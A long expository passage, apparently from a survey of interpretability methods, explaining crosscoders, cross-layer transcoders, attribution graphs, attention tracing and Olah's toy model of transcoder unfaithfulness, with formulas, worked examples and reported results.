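Direction lengths also don't show which layers determine a feature's strength. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured this separately. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models, set one layer's activation to zero in the crosscoder's input, and recorded how much each feature's strength changed:

$$S_i^{(\ell)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{f_i(\mathbf{x}) - f_i(\mathbf{x}\text{ without layer }\ell)}{f_i(\mathbf{x})}\right|\right], \qquad c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^{(\ell)}}{\max_\ell S_i^{(\ell)}} .$$

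A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. $c_i$ is the feature's functional coherence. It is 1 if the strength depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. For example, if removing one layer changes the strength by 90% and removing any of the other seven changes it by 10%, then $c_i = (0.9 + 0.7)/0.9 \approx 1.8$.

Demou and colleagues use the term norm coherence for the same ratio with direction lengths in place of $S_i^{(\ell)}$. On Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. Features that appeared to span nearly all the layers got most of their strength from one or two of them.

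The crosscoder loss does little to make features read from more than one layer. It sums reconstruction errors computed separately at each layer, and no term ties a feature's encoder at one layer to its encoder at another. If one layer is enough to detect a feature, the loss doesn't penalise the encoder for ignoring the others.

A low score therefore doesn't prove that a feature is absent from the other layers. If the residual stream carries the same variable through all eight layers, the encoder can detect it at one layer and the decoder can still correctly write it at all eight. A weakly causal crosscoder does this by design, so its functional coherence is always 1. The finding is stronger evidence against the claim that several layers build these features jointly, since the encoder barely combines information from different layers.

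### Factorised masked crosscoders

Demou and colleagues changed the crosscoder in two ways to make its features depend on more layers. They first tied the layers' weights together. In the simpler of their two versions, coordinate $j$ of feature $i$'s encoder at layer $\ell$ is

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} W_{jr}\,U_{ir}\,V_{\ell r} .$$

Each $r$ combines a direction in activation space ($W$) with a pattern across layers ($V$), and all features share these building blocks. Only the weights $U_{i1}, \dots, U_{iR}$ are specific to feature $i$, so changing one of them during training changes the feature's encoder at several layers together. The decoder has the same form. The main results use a more flexible version that multiplies small matrices instead of single numbers and has about as many parameters as a standard crosscoder.

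The other change is masking, which sets each layer's input to zero with a probability of 5% on each training token. The crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. At least one layer is missing on about a third of tokens, since $1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$. A feature that reads from several layers can often still be detected when one is missing, unlike a feature that reads only from the missing layer.

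Factorisation alone didn't raise functional coherence, but adding masking roughly doubled it. The most coherent features in Gemma 2 2B included one for verbs of advocacy (7.1) and one for US states and cities (6.9). A feature for digits scored 1.0, although it wrote to most layers.

Demou and colleagues tested whether the features were useful by picking the single feature that best identified each labelled class, such as a profession or a programming language. The table gives average F1 scores on six tasks, in per cent.

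| Model | SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Standard crosscoders did much worse than SAEs on three of the four models. Factorised crosscoders did better than either, but their scores were highest without masking, when functional coherence was low. So the better scores can't come from reading more layers. Sharing weights seems to help for some other reason, and making features depend on more layers reduces that gain.

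Factorisation also reduced reconstruction error by about 25–50% compared with standard crosscoders, but on Gemma 2 2B the error was still higher than the SAE's (2.03 vs. 1.58).

Demou and colleagues also asked a language model to judge whether each feature represented a meaningful concept or a surface pattern such as punctuation. Of the 16,384 features in the Gemma dictionary, the number judged clearly meaningful rose from 405 to 3,319 with both changes. They caution that the language model didn't always make this distinction reliably and that they trained each variant only once per model.

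### Crosscoders for two models

Crosscoders can also read from two models instead of several layers, which lets researchers look for features that only one model has. Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning. Of a million features, between four and five thousand were specific to each version, but most of these were hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues likewise found that features exclusive to one model tended to be active more often and to respond to several unrelated things.

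These comparisons can also test whether the model uses the features. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* (2026), Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics. The features specific to one version reappeared across random seeds, but removing them on 100 problems had no detectable effect on the task beyond that of a random control of the same size. A test on 100 problems could miss a small effect.

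### From a proof to a measure of interaction

A crosscoder finds features but doesn't explain how they combine in an MLP. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to measure how much this leaves unexplained. It starts from compact proofs, which are short proofs that a model performs well on a dataset. Running the model on every example also proves this, but takes the most computation. If researchers understand the model, they should be able to prove nearly as strong a result with less computation.

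The proof works through the layers in order and bounds the error of the crosscoder's reconstruction at each. If $F_\ell$ is the computation of layer $\ell$ and $\varepsilon_{\ell-1}$ is the bound at the previous layer, then

$$\big\lVert \mathbf{x}^{(\ell)} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(\ell)} \big\rVert \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \big\lVert F_\ell\big(\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(\ell-1)}\big) - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(\ell)} \big\rVert .$$

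The constant $K_\ell$ is the largest factor by which the layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs. The last term compares what the layer computes from one reconstruction with the crosscoder's reconstruction at the next layer.

This last term is easy to calculate if each feature passes through the layer independently, because one can compute each feature's effect in advance and add them up. The error in this sum is the part due to interaction, which here means several features affecting the same neuron.

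For an MLP, the proof keeps only the dominant feature at each neuron, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input on that token. Suppose feature $i$ is dominant at neuron $n$, which has input weights $\mathbf{w}_n$ and output vector $\mathbf{v}_n$. Any other feature $j$ then adds to the error bound by

$$I_n(i,j) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{v}_n \rVert}{s}\,\big|f_j\,(\mathbf{w}_n \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)\big| ,$$

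where $s$ is a typical size of the residual stream and makes layers comparable. If three features contribute 2, 0.5 and −0.3 to a neuron, the dominant one accounts for $2/2.8 \approx 71\%$ of the total size, and the other two add in proportion to 0.5 and 0.3.

This measure can overstate interaction. If three features contribute 2, 0.5 and 0.3 to a ReLU neuron with no bias, the output is 2.8, the sum of what each would produce alone. The measure still counts 0.8 of that as interaction. The researchers compared it with Shapley-Taylor indices, which test how the neuron responds to different combinations of features and take far longer to compute. Removing features according to either method gave similar results.

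### Training against interaction

The researchers added the average contribution of all non-dominant features to the crosscoder's loss as a penalty. They tested this mainly on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model that writes children's stories, with 1,536 crosscoder features and about 20 active per token. The penalty raised the dominant feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Raising the share to 92% increased the reconstruction loss by 25%. The tradeoff was similar on Pythia models with up to a billion parameters.

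They then kept only the dominant feature at each neuron and measured how much of the MLP's benefit to the model's predictions remained, compared with silencing the MLP. In the second layer, a crosscoder with a moderate penalty preserved 63% of what its full reconstruction recovered, while a standard crosscoder preserved 10%. The dominant feature can differ between neurons, so this doesn't mean one feature per token is enough. Feature descriptions were about as accurate with the penalty as without it.

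These percentages are relative to the crosscoder's own reconstruction, which gets much worse with depth. With all features included, the reconstruction recovered more than 90% of the MLP's benefit in the first layer but only 13% in the last. A stronger penalty also halved the share recovered in the second layer. Even if one feature per neuron preserved most of the last layer's reconstruction, it would still miss most of the MLP's benefit.

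The error terms are also too large for a useful proof about the whole model, and no equivalent measure exists yet for attention or layer normalisation. For now, the measure is useful for finding features that act together. When the researchers grouped features by how strongly they interacted, a language model picked the missing member of a group from five candidates 66% of the time, against 20% by guessing.

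The penalty can't remove every interaction. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, each neuron combines a sine and a cosine, and both are necessary for the calculation. Reconstruction failed in that model once the dominant feature's share exceeded about 60%.

In other cases, a crosscoder might lower the penalty by merging features, as an SAE can with colour and shape. If a neuron adds the model's directions for red and square, separate crosscoder features for the two each contribute half of its input. A merged "red square" feature contributes all of it, so the measured interaction is zero even though the neuron still combines two of the model's own features.

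## How do cross-layer transcoders trace a model's answer to a prompt?

Like a transcoder, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) predicts MLP outputs, but each of its features can write to many layers, as a crosscoder's can. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used CLTs to draw attribution graphs, which show the features active on one prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the model's answer. They studied two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

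### One encoder, many decoders

Each feature of a CLT belongs to one layer and reads the vector $\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}$ that enters the MLP there. It can write to the output of that MLP and of every later one. The strengths and the reconstructed MLP outputs are

$$\mathbf{f}^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_e^{(\ell)}\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_d^{(k\to\ell)}\,\mathbf{f}^{(k)} .$$

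A feature has one strength per token but a separate direction for each layer it writes to. The reconstruction of the third MLP's output, for example, sums contributions from features in layers 1, 2 and 3. A cross-layer transcoder for a model with $L$ layers therefore needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, compared with $L$ for per-layer transcoders. For a 36-layer model, that means 666 matrices instead of 36.

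All layers have to train together, because the error at one layer depends on features from every earlier layer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \big\lVert \mathbf{y}^{(\ell)} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{(\ell)} \big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\Big(c\,\big\lVert \mathbf{D}_i^{(\ell)} \big\rVert_2\, f_i^{(\ell)}\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{D}_i^{(\ell)}$ is all of a feature's directions joined into one long vector, and $c$ is a constant. The function tanh rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off at 1. If $c\lVert \mathbf{D}_i \rVert = 1$, strengths of 0.5, 3 and 6 cost about $0.46\lambda$, $0.995\lambda$ and $\lambda$. Doubling the strength of a clearly active feature costs almost nothing, so the penalty comes close to counting active features and should cause little shrinkage.

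As with crosscoders, joining the directions into one vector reduces the penalty for sharing a feature across layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, a strongly active feature adds at most $\lambda$ to the loss, however many layers it writes to.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on a token and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on a token and an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B about 3,800 hours. They found that CLTs did at least as well as per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because a CLT needs fewer features in total.

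### Cross-layer superposition

A model can spread a feature over neurons in several layers, not only over many neurons in one layer as in ordinary superposition. This cross-layer superposition is possible because every MLP adds to the same residual stream. Suppose the MLPs at layers 5 and 6 each respond to "Copenhagen" and each write half of the same vector. Later layers read only the sum. Per-layer transcoders need a Copenhagen feature in each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one layer 5 feature that writes to both MLP outputs.

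Ameisen and colleagues suggest that models also amplify the same information in layer after layer to keep it readable. In many models, including the 18-layer one, the residual stream vector gets longer with depth, and each layer rescales it before reading it. If its length doubles between layers 5 and 12, a vector written at layer 5 has only half its original effect on what layer 12 reads.

One example uses the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The graph from per-layer transcoders contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) represented all of these with features in layer 1. The average path from the prompt to the answer was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT.

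Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to have gaps. If one transcoder in a chain of seven lacks a Copenhagen feature, a researcher can't trace the path back past that layer. But a CLT can skip steps that the model takes. And, as with crosscoders, a feature that writes to many layers doesn't show whether those layers computed it jointly or only amplified it.

### Replacing the MLPs

A replacement model is the original model with its MLPs replaced by transcoders or, in this case, by a CLT. Attention runs as usual. Running the replacement model is a hard test of a CLT because reconstruction errors build up across layers, as they do when SAEs are inserted at every layer.

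With the largest CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the 18-layer model's on 50% of test prompts. Per-layer transcoders did worse, as did the model's own neurons with all weak activations set to zero. The test included only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This leaves out many easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text would presumably be higher.

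A replacement that often gives a different answer is a poor basis for explaining the original answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model with three further changes:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and fix every attention pattern at its recorded value.
2. Fix the number by which each normalisation step divides.
3. At every layer and token, add the CLT's error term as a constant.

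On that prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original model. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence for the CLT. Even a CLT with random weights would match, but the error terms would then account for nearly everything.

After these changes, the only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own threshold, so the total input to a feature is the sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

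### Building a graph for one answer

One of the published graphs explains how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised its acronym.

The graph has a node for each token in the prompt, each active feature, each error term and each likely next token. A feature that is active on two tokens gets two nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nothing in the graph explains them.

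An edge is an attribution like the one between two transcoder features, except that the source feature may write to the residual stream at several layers before the target reads it. Suppose a layer 2 feature has a strength of 3, and its directions for layers 2, 3 and 4 have dot products of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with the encoder vector of a layer 5 feature. The direct contribution is $3 \times (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 3$. The source feature's directions for layer 5 and beyond don't count, because the target reads the residual stream before those MLPs write to it. Paths through the fixed attention heads add further terms, including some from one token to another. One backward pass gives all of a node's incoming edges.

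Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the influence of one node on another along paths of every length. They rank the nodes by their influence on the answer and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of it. They then prune the edges in a similar way, keeping 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

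A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, many of which have the same role. For example, three features are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, all that matters is that the word starts with D, and all three promote the same later features. The researchers therefore merged them by hand into one group, called a supernode.

This grouping is subjective, but it's hard to avoid because features are often narrower than the step a researcher wants to describe. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They also tried to group features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that would reduce the manual work.

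After grouping, the "DAG" graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word's features activate features that promote its first letter in the right position. These letter features contribute to a feature for saying "DAG" and to the answer itself. Other features detect that the text is in the middle of an acronym that starts with N. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, an effect the graph leaves out.

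### Testing the graph on the original model

Because the graph describes the local replacement model, the researchers had to check it against the original model. They reversed the sign of every feature strength in one supernode and measured the effect on the other supernodes. Suppressing a word's features weakened the features for its first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA" followed by another letter, as expected from the graph.

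Some of this agreement is almost automatic. If the graph has a direct edge from feature A to feature B, reducing A nearly always reduces B's input, because the edge and the intervention use the same directions and the same fixed attention patterns. It is more informative to test effects further along a path, such as whether changing A also changes a feature that depends on B.

To measure these effects, a researcher has to avoid counting the same change twice. A CLT feature may write to layers 2 and 3, but in the original model the change at layer 2 may already cause the one at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate in advance the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers, hold them fixed, and let only the layers after that range respond. They usually chose the range that gave the largest effect, which makes the test easier to pass. Some groups of features needed much stronger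 interventions. Reversing the single feature for saying "A" in the second position barely affected the answer, but setting the feature to minus five times its original strength changed it.

For "36+59=", Haiku's graph correctly separated the path for the sum's approximate size from the path for its last digit. But it didn't reliably predict how the answer would change when the researchers suppressed features. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The answer was still roughly the right size, but it ended in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

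In a broader test on 20 prompts, the team removed each feature in turn and measured the change in later features. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. So the graphs rank the influence of features on one another fairly well, although a rank correlation doesn't show whether they get the size of an effect right.

### Replacement and completeness scores

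Error nodes limit how much a graph can explain. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that comes from the prompt's tokens along paths with no error nodes. For the completeness score, they calculate the share of each node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, then average these shares, giving more weight to nodes that influence the answer more.

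Suppose a graph is a single chain from a token through four features to the answer. Each feature and the answer get 90% of their input from the previous node and 10% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. With only two features in the chain, the completeness score is still 0.9, but the replacement score rises to $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$.

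This probably explains much of the advantage of CLTs. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the published scores were:

| Dictionary (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

On this one prompt, the two graphs explain individual steps about equally well, but the CLT graph explains far more of the whole path. Across the team's 260 test prompts, moving from per-layer transcoders to CLTs improved the average scores more than any other change.

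Pruning lowers the scores because the influence of removed nodes counts as error. On another acronym prompt, the default setting, which keeps 80% of the influence, left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Keeping 95% raised completeness to 0.87 but left 236 nodes to interpret.

Error nodes can hide nearly all of the model's computation on unusual text. When the researchers scrambled the letters in a request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused the request, but they couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

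Neither score covers features that stayed inactive, even when their inactivity is the reason for an answer. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress the features for being unable to answer a question. To explain an invented answer, a researcher has to know why these "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph normally leaves inactive features out. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up person, Michael Batkin.

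### What fixed attention hides

Fixing the attention patterns keeps the edges linear, but the graph then can't show why the model attended to a particular token. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a direct edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the word but leaves out the interesting part, how it found the right word to copy.

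The same problem affects a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that their graphs are close to useless for many prompts of this kind.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention by splitting a head's score into pairs of features. Before the model converts scores into attention weights, the score between two tokens is $\mathbf{x}_q^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k$, where $\mathbf{x}_q$ is the residual stream at the token that attends and $\mathbf{x}_k$ is the residual stream at the token it attends to. If SAEs write both vectors as sums of features, with strengths $f_i$ and $g_j$, the score becomes

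$$\sum_{i,j} f_i\,g_j\,\big(\mathbf{d}_i^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{d}_j\big) + \text{terms that involve a bias or an error}.$$

Makelov and colleagues had used a very similar method with three known variables on each side. This method uses SAE features instead, so it can apply to any prompt, but 50 active features at each token already give 2,500 pairs.

A researcher also needs to know which attention heads carried each edge in the graph, but there are too many routes between distant layers to check. If each layer has 12 heads and a route can pass through one or none of them, five layers allow $13^5$, or about 371,000, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by building the graph from SAEs on the residual stream of every layer, so each edge crosses one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. However, edges through an MLP are then no longer linear, and keeping them linear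 was the main reason for using transcoders.

The team also tried alternatives that keep the transcoders. One, the multitoken transcoder, replaces the attention step with sparse features. Each feature moves information between tokens using its own weighted combination of the layer's attention patterns, according to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. But reconstruction errors built up across layers and dominated the attributions, so the team chose the SAEs.

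With this method, they found that the heads that copy "Sally" respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by carrying information to it from the first "Aunt". The researchers removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from "Sally", but only from the information that between 3% and 10% of the heads use to decide where to attend. Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

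In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads tend to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context requires a choice. This finding confirmed a guess that Ameisen and colleagues could not test with their graphs.

The decomposition explains a head's score for one pair of tokens, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because other features lowered the scores of competing tokens. Kamath and colleagues can calculate these negative contributions but still have to look for the important ones by hand.

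Other papers approach attention differently. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, divide the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. The head's score is high when query and key features align in one of these parts. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trains Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention. Combined with transcoders in a two-layer model, Lorsa produced a clear graph of copying like that in the "Sally" prompt, but the model was too small to show much else.

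Further training can also make the model itself easier to trace. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 further with a penalty on connections between tokens. Afterwards, it used only 0.22% of its attention connections, while its prediction loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. They report that the heads behind each edge are much easier to identify in CLT graphs of the new model. However, these graphs explain the retrained model, and the original may have reached the same answers differently.

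### Cross-Layer TopK

The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which controls the number of active features only indirectly, through the penalty. TopK would fix that number, but using the same number for every layer ignores that some layers are harder to reconstruct. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead sets one limit for the whole model. On each token, it ranks the features of all layers together by their strength times the length of each feature's joined direction vector, and keeps the highest.

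Suppose one layer has features with scores of 5 and 4, another has features with scores of 1 and 0.5, and only two features can be active in total. TopK within each layer keeps the highest-scoring feature from each, the 5 and the 1, while Cross-Layer TopK keeps the two highest scores overall, the 5 and the 4.

Zhuo and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, using 32,768 features per layer and allowing at most 360 active features in total. Their JumpReLU baseline used a penalty from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 that pushes the number of active features (L0) toward a chosen value.

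| Method | L0 | Variance unexplained | Dead features | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Batch TopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | not reported | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK gave most of the middle layers 12 to 14 active features each and the last layer fewer than one on average. Reconstruction was better than with TopK within each layer in 27 layers and worse in the last nine. Layer 3 received almost 14 features although it is easy to reconstruct, probably because its features can also help reconstruct every later layer.

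The gain over TopK within each layer is modest. The replacement score rose by 0.04 on 100 prompts, and Zhuo and colleagues don't report how much it varies between prompts or training runs. The comparison with JumpReLU is harder to interpret. The JumpReLU CLT was probably poorly tuned, since 41% of its features were dead, and Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that JumpReLU is sensitive to the weight of its penalty. It also had the second-highest replacement score despite the worst reconstruction, which they attribute to its larger number of active features. Replacement scores are therefore hard to compare between CLTs with different numbers of active features (L0).

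Batch TopK did slightly better than Cross-Layer TopK during training, leaving 26.98% of the variance unexplained. But when someone studies a single prompt, there is no batch to choose features from, so each feature needs a fixed threshold. The estimated thresholds were too high, especially for rare features, so only 289 features were active on average.

Knowing the exact number of active features in advance also makes it easier to skip the inactive ones during decoding. Skipping them made each training step 2.9 times as fast as the team's baseline. Larger CLTs should help too, since doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features reduced it by about 9%. But the number of decoder matrices still grows with the square of the number of layers, which kept Zhuo and colleagues from training larger CLTs. They released their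 CLT's weights, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training others and computing graphs.

### Planning in Qwen-3

Researchers can build the same kind of graph from per-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for models that process both images and text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* does it for Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to find out whether they choose a word in advance and adapt the text leading up to it.

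In one task, models have to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" reliably. In its graph, features for "accountant" are active before the model writes the article, and they activate features that promote "an".

Setting such planning features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" in cases they had gotten right. Multiplying the features by five helped in cases the models had gotten wrong, but multiplying random features didn't.

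A further experiment tested whether the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly or through the intermediate features. When the researchers changed the planning features but held all other features fixed, the effects were much weaker, and strengthening the planning features hurt as often as it helped. So the intermediate features seem to matter, as the graph suggests.

The models planned much less when completing rhyming couplets. In the larger ones, features for the rhyme sound were active at the end of the first line, and attention carried them to a point near the end of the second. Replacing these features with those of another rhyme made the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switch to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the new second line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line had, so the models apparently represented the rhyme sound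 without using it to choose the words leading up to the rhyme.

Part of this explanation depends on attention, which the graphs hold fixed, so the researchers needed separate interventions to show that features for approaching the end of a line make the model attend back to the end of the previous line. They studied one family of models to focus on the effects of size, and note that a lack of transcoders for similarly capable models currently hinders comparisons with other families.

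## Can a replacement reproduce a model's outputs by a different mechanism?

A transcoder or cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can match a model's outputs while computing them differently. Researchers have shown this in two toy models with known mechanisms, which they had written by hand. It is much less certain how often this happens in language models.

### Describing a vector and replacing a computation

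Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that transcoders introduced a risk that SAEs don't have. An SAE describes a vector the model has already computed. If its features are readable and reconstruct the vector well, they validly describe its contents, even if they make the model's next step hard to follow. A transcoder replaces a step of the computation. It can have readable features and low error on its training text but compute its output by different rules than the MLP. Someone who then takes the rules in the transcoder's weights to be the model's will be wrong, and may find out only when an unusual input makes their outputs differ.

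Sorting algorithms can produce the same result by different procedures. A transcoder has less freedom to do this, because it has to match the MLP's output at every layer after a single nonlinearity. Two sorting programs that had to agree on memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. This restriction may partly explain why transcoders recovered a model's known features better than SAEs did in *Sparse Transformer*. Olah's toy model shows that the restriction isn't always enough to ensure the same mechanism.

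### A transcoder that learns a data point

The model in Olah's example computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each input coordinate is either zero or a random number between $-1$ and $1$. A transcoder trained on this model learns almost exactly these neurons as its features. Olah used a tanh penalty, which approximates the number of active features. With an ordinary L1 penalty, the transcoder learned duplicate features.

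He then replaced a fraction of the training inputs with one fixed vector, $\mathbf{p} = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The model treats $\mathbf{p}$ like any other input. But when $\mathbf{p}$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that detects $\mathbf{p}$ and writes $\mathbf{p}$:

$$\mathbf{p}\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\kappa\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b),$$

where $\kappa$ and $b$ are positive constants. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The features for the first three coordinates also changed, so that they no longer responded to $\mathbf{p}$.

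A datapoint feature lowers the penalty because it replaces three active features with one. It requires a repeated input in the training data and a loss that rewards sparsity. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty and found that their product determined whether the feature appeared, so a strong penalty can make up for less repetition. Both conditions hold for transcoders trained on ordinary text, which repeats licences, boilerplate and famous quotations. A datapoint feature would be correct if the language model had also memorised the passage, which it may well have done, but the transcoder's loss can't distinguish that case from one where the model hasn't.

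An example with three coordinates shows what goes wrong on other inputs. Assume none of the coordinates is negative, so the correct output equals the input. Suppose the datapoint feature is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes $(1, 1, 1)$. The feature for the first coordinate is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3)$, and the other two have the same form.

| Input | Correct output | Transcoder's output |
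|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 0)$ |
| $(1, 1, 1)$ | $(1, 1, 1)$ | $(1, 1, 1)$ |
| $(1, 1, 0)$ | $(1, 1, 0)$ | $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ |

If inputs like $(1, 1, 0)$ are rare in the training data, the average error stays low and the researcher has no reason to suspect a problem.

### Matching the Jacobian

The outputs agree on $\mathbf{p}$, but the Jacobians don't. In the three-coordinate example, they are

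$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising the first input coordinate changes only the first output in the model, but it raises all three outputs in the transcoder because they all depend on the same feature.

Olah therefore adds a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, $\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2$, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Here, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. (The Jacobian SAEs of Farnik and colleagues instead penalise the size of the Jacobian's entries, without comparing them to a correct answer.)

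Computing full Jacobians would take far too much computation in a real model. Instead, one can multiply both Jacobians by a random vector $\mathbf{v}$ and compare the results, because the average of $\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\mathbf{v} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\mathbf{v}\rVert_2^2$ is proportional to the full penalty. If each coordinate of $\mathbf{v}$ is randomly $1$ or $-1$, the example gives 12 when all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is $\tfrac14 \times 12 + \tfrac34 \times 4 = 6$, as expected.

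With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared. The features for the first three coordinates were still slightly off.

Olah cautions that a transcoder could satisfy the method's penalty by adding features with large weights and very negative biases. These features would barely be active, so they would add little to an L1 penalty, but they would have large derivatives. The tanh penalty reduces the advantage of adding such features.

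Olah also doubts that a perfect Jacobian match is desirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, the Jacobian will have one large component for that feature and perhaps nine small ones for the others. A good transcoder should ignore those nine, so nobody knows how much mismatch is acceptable. Olah asks readers to treat the note as preliminary.

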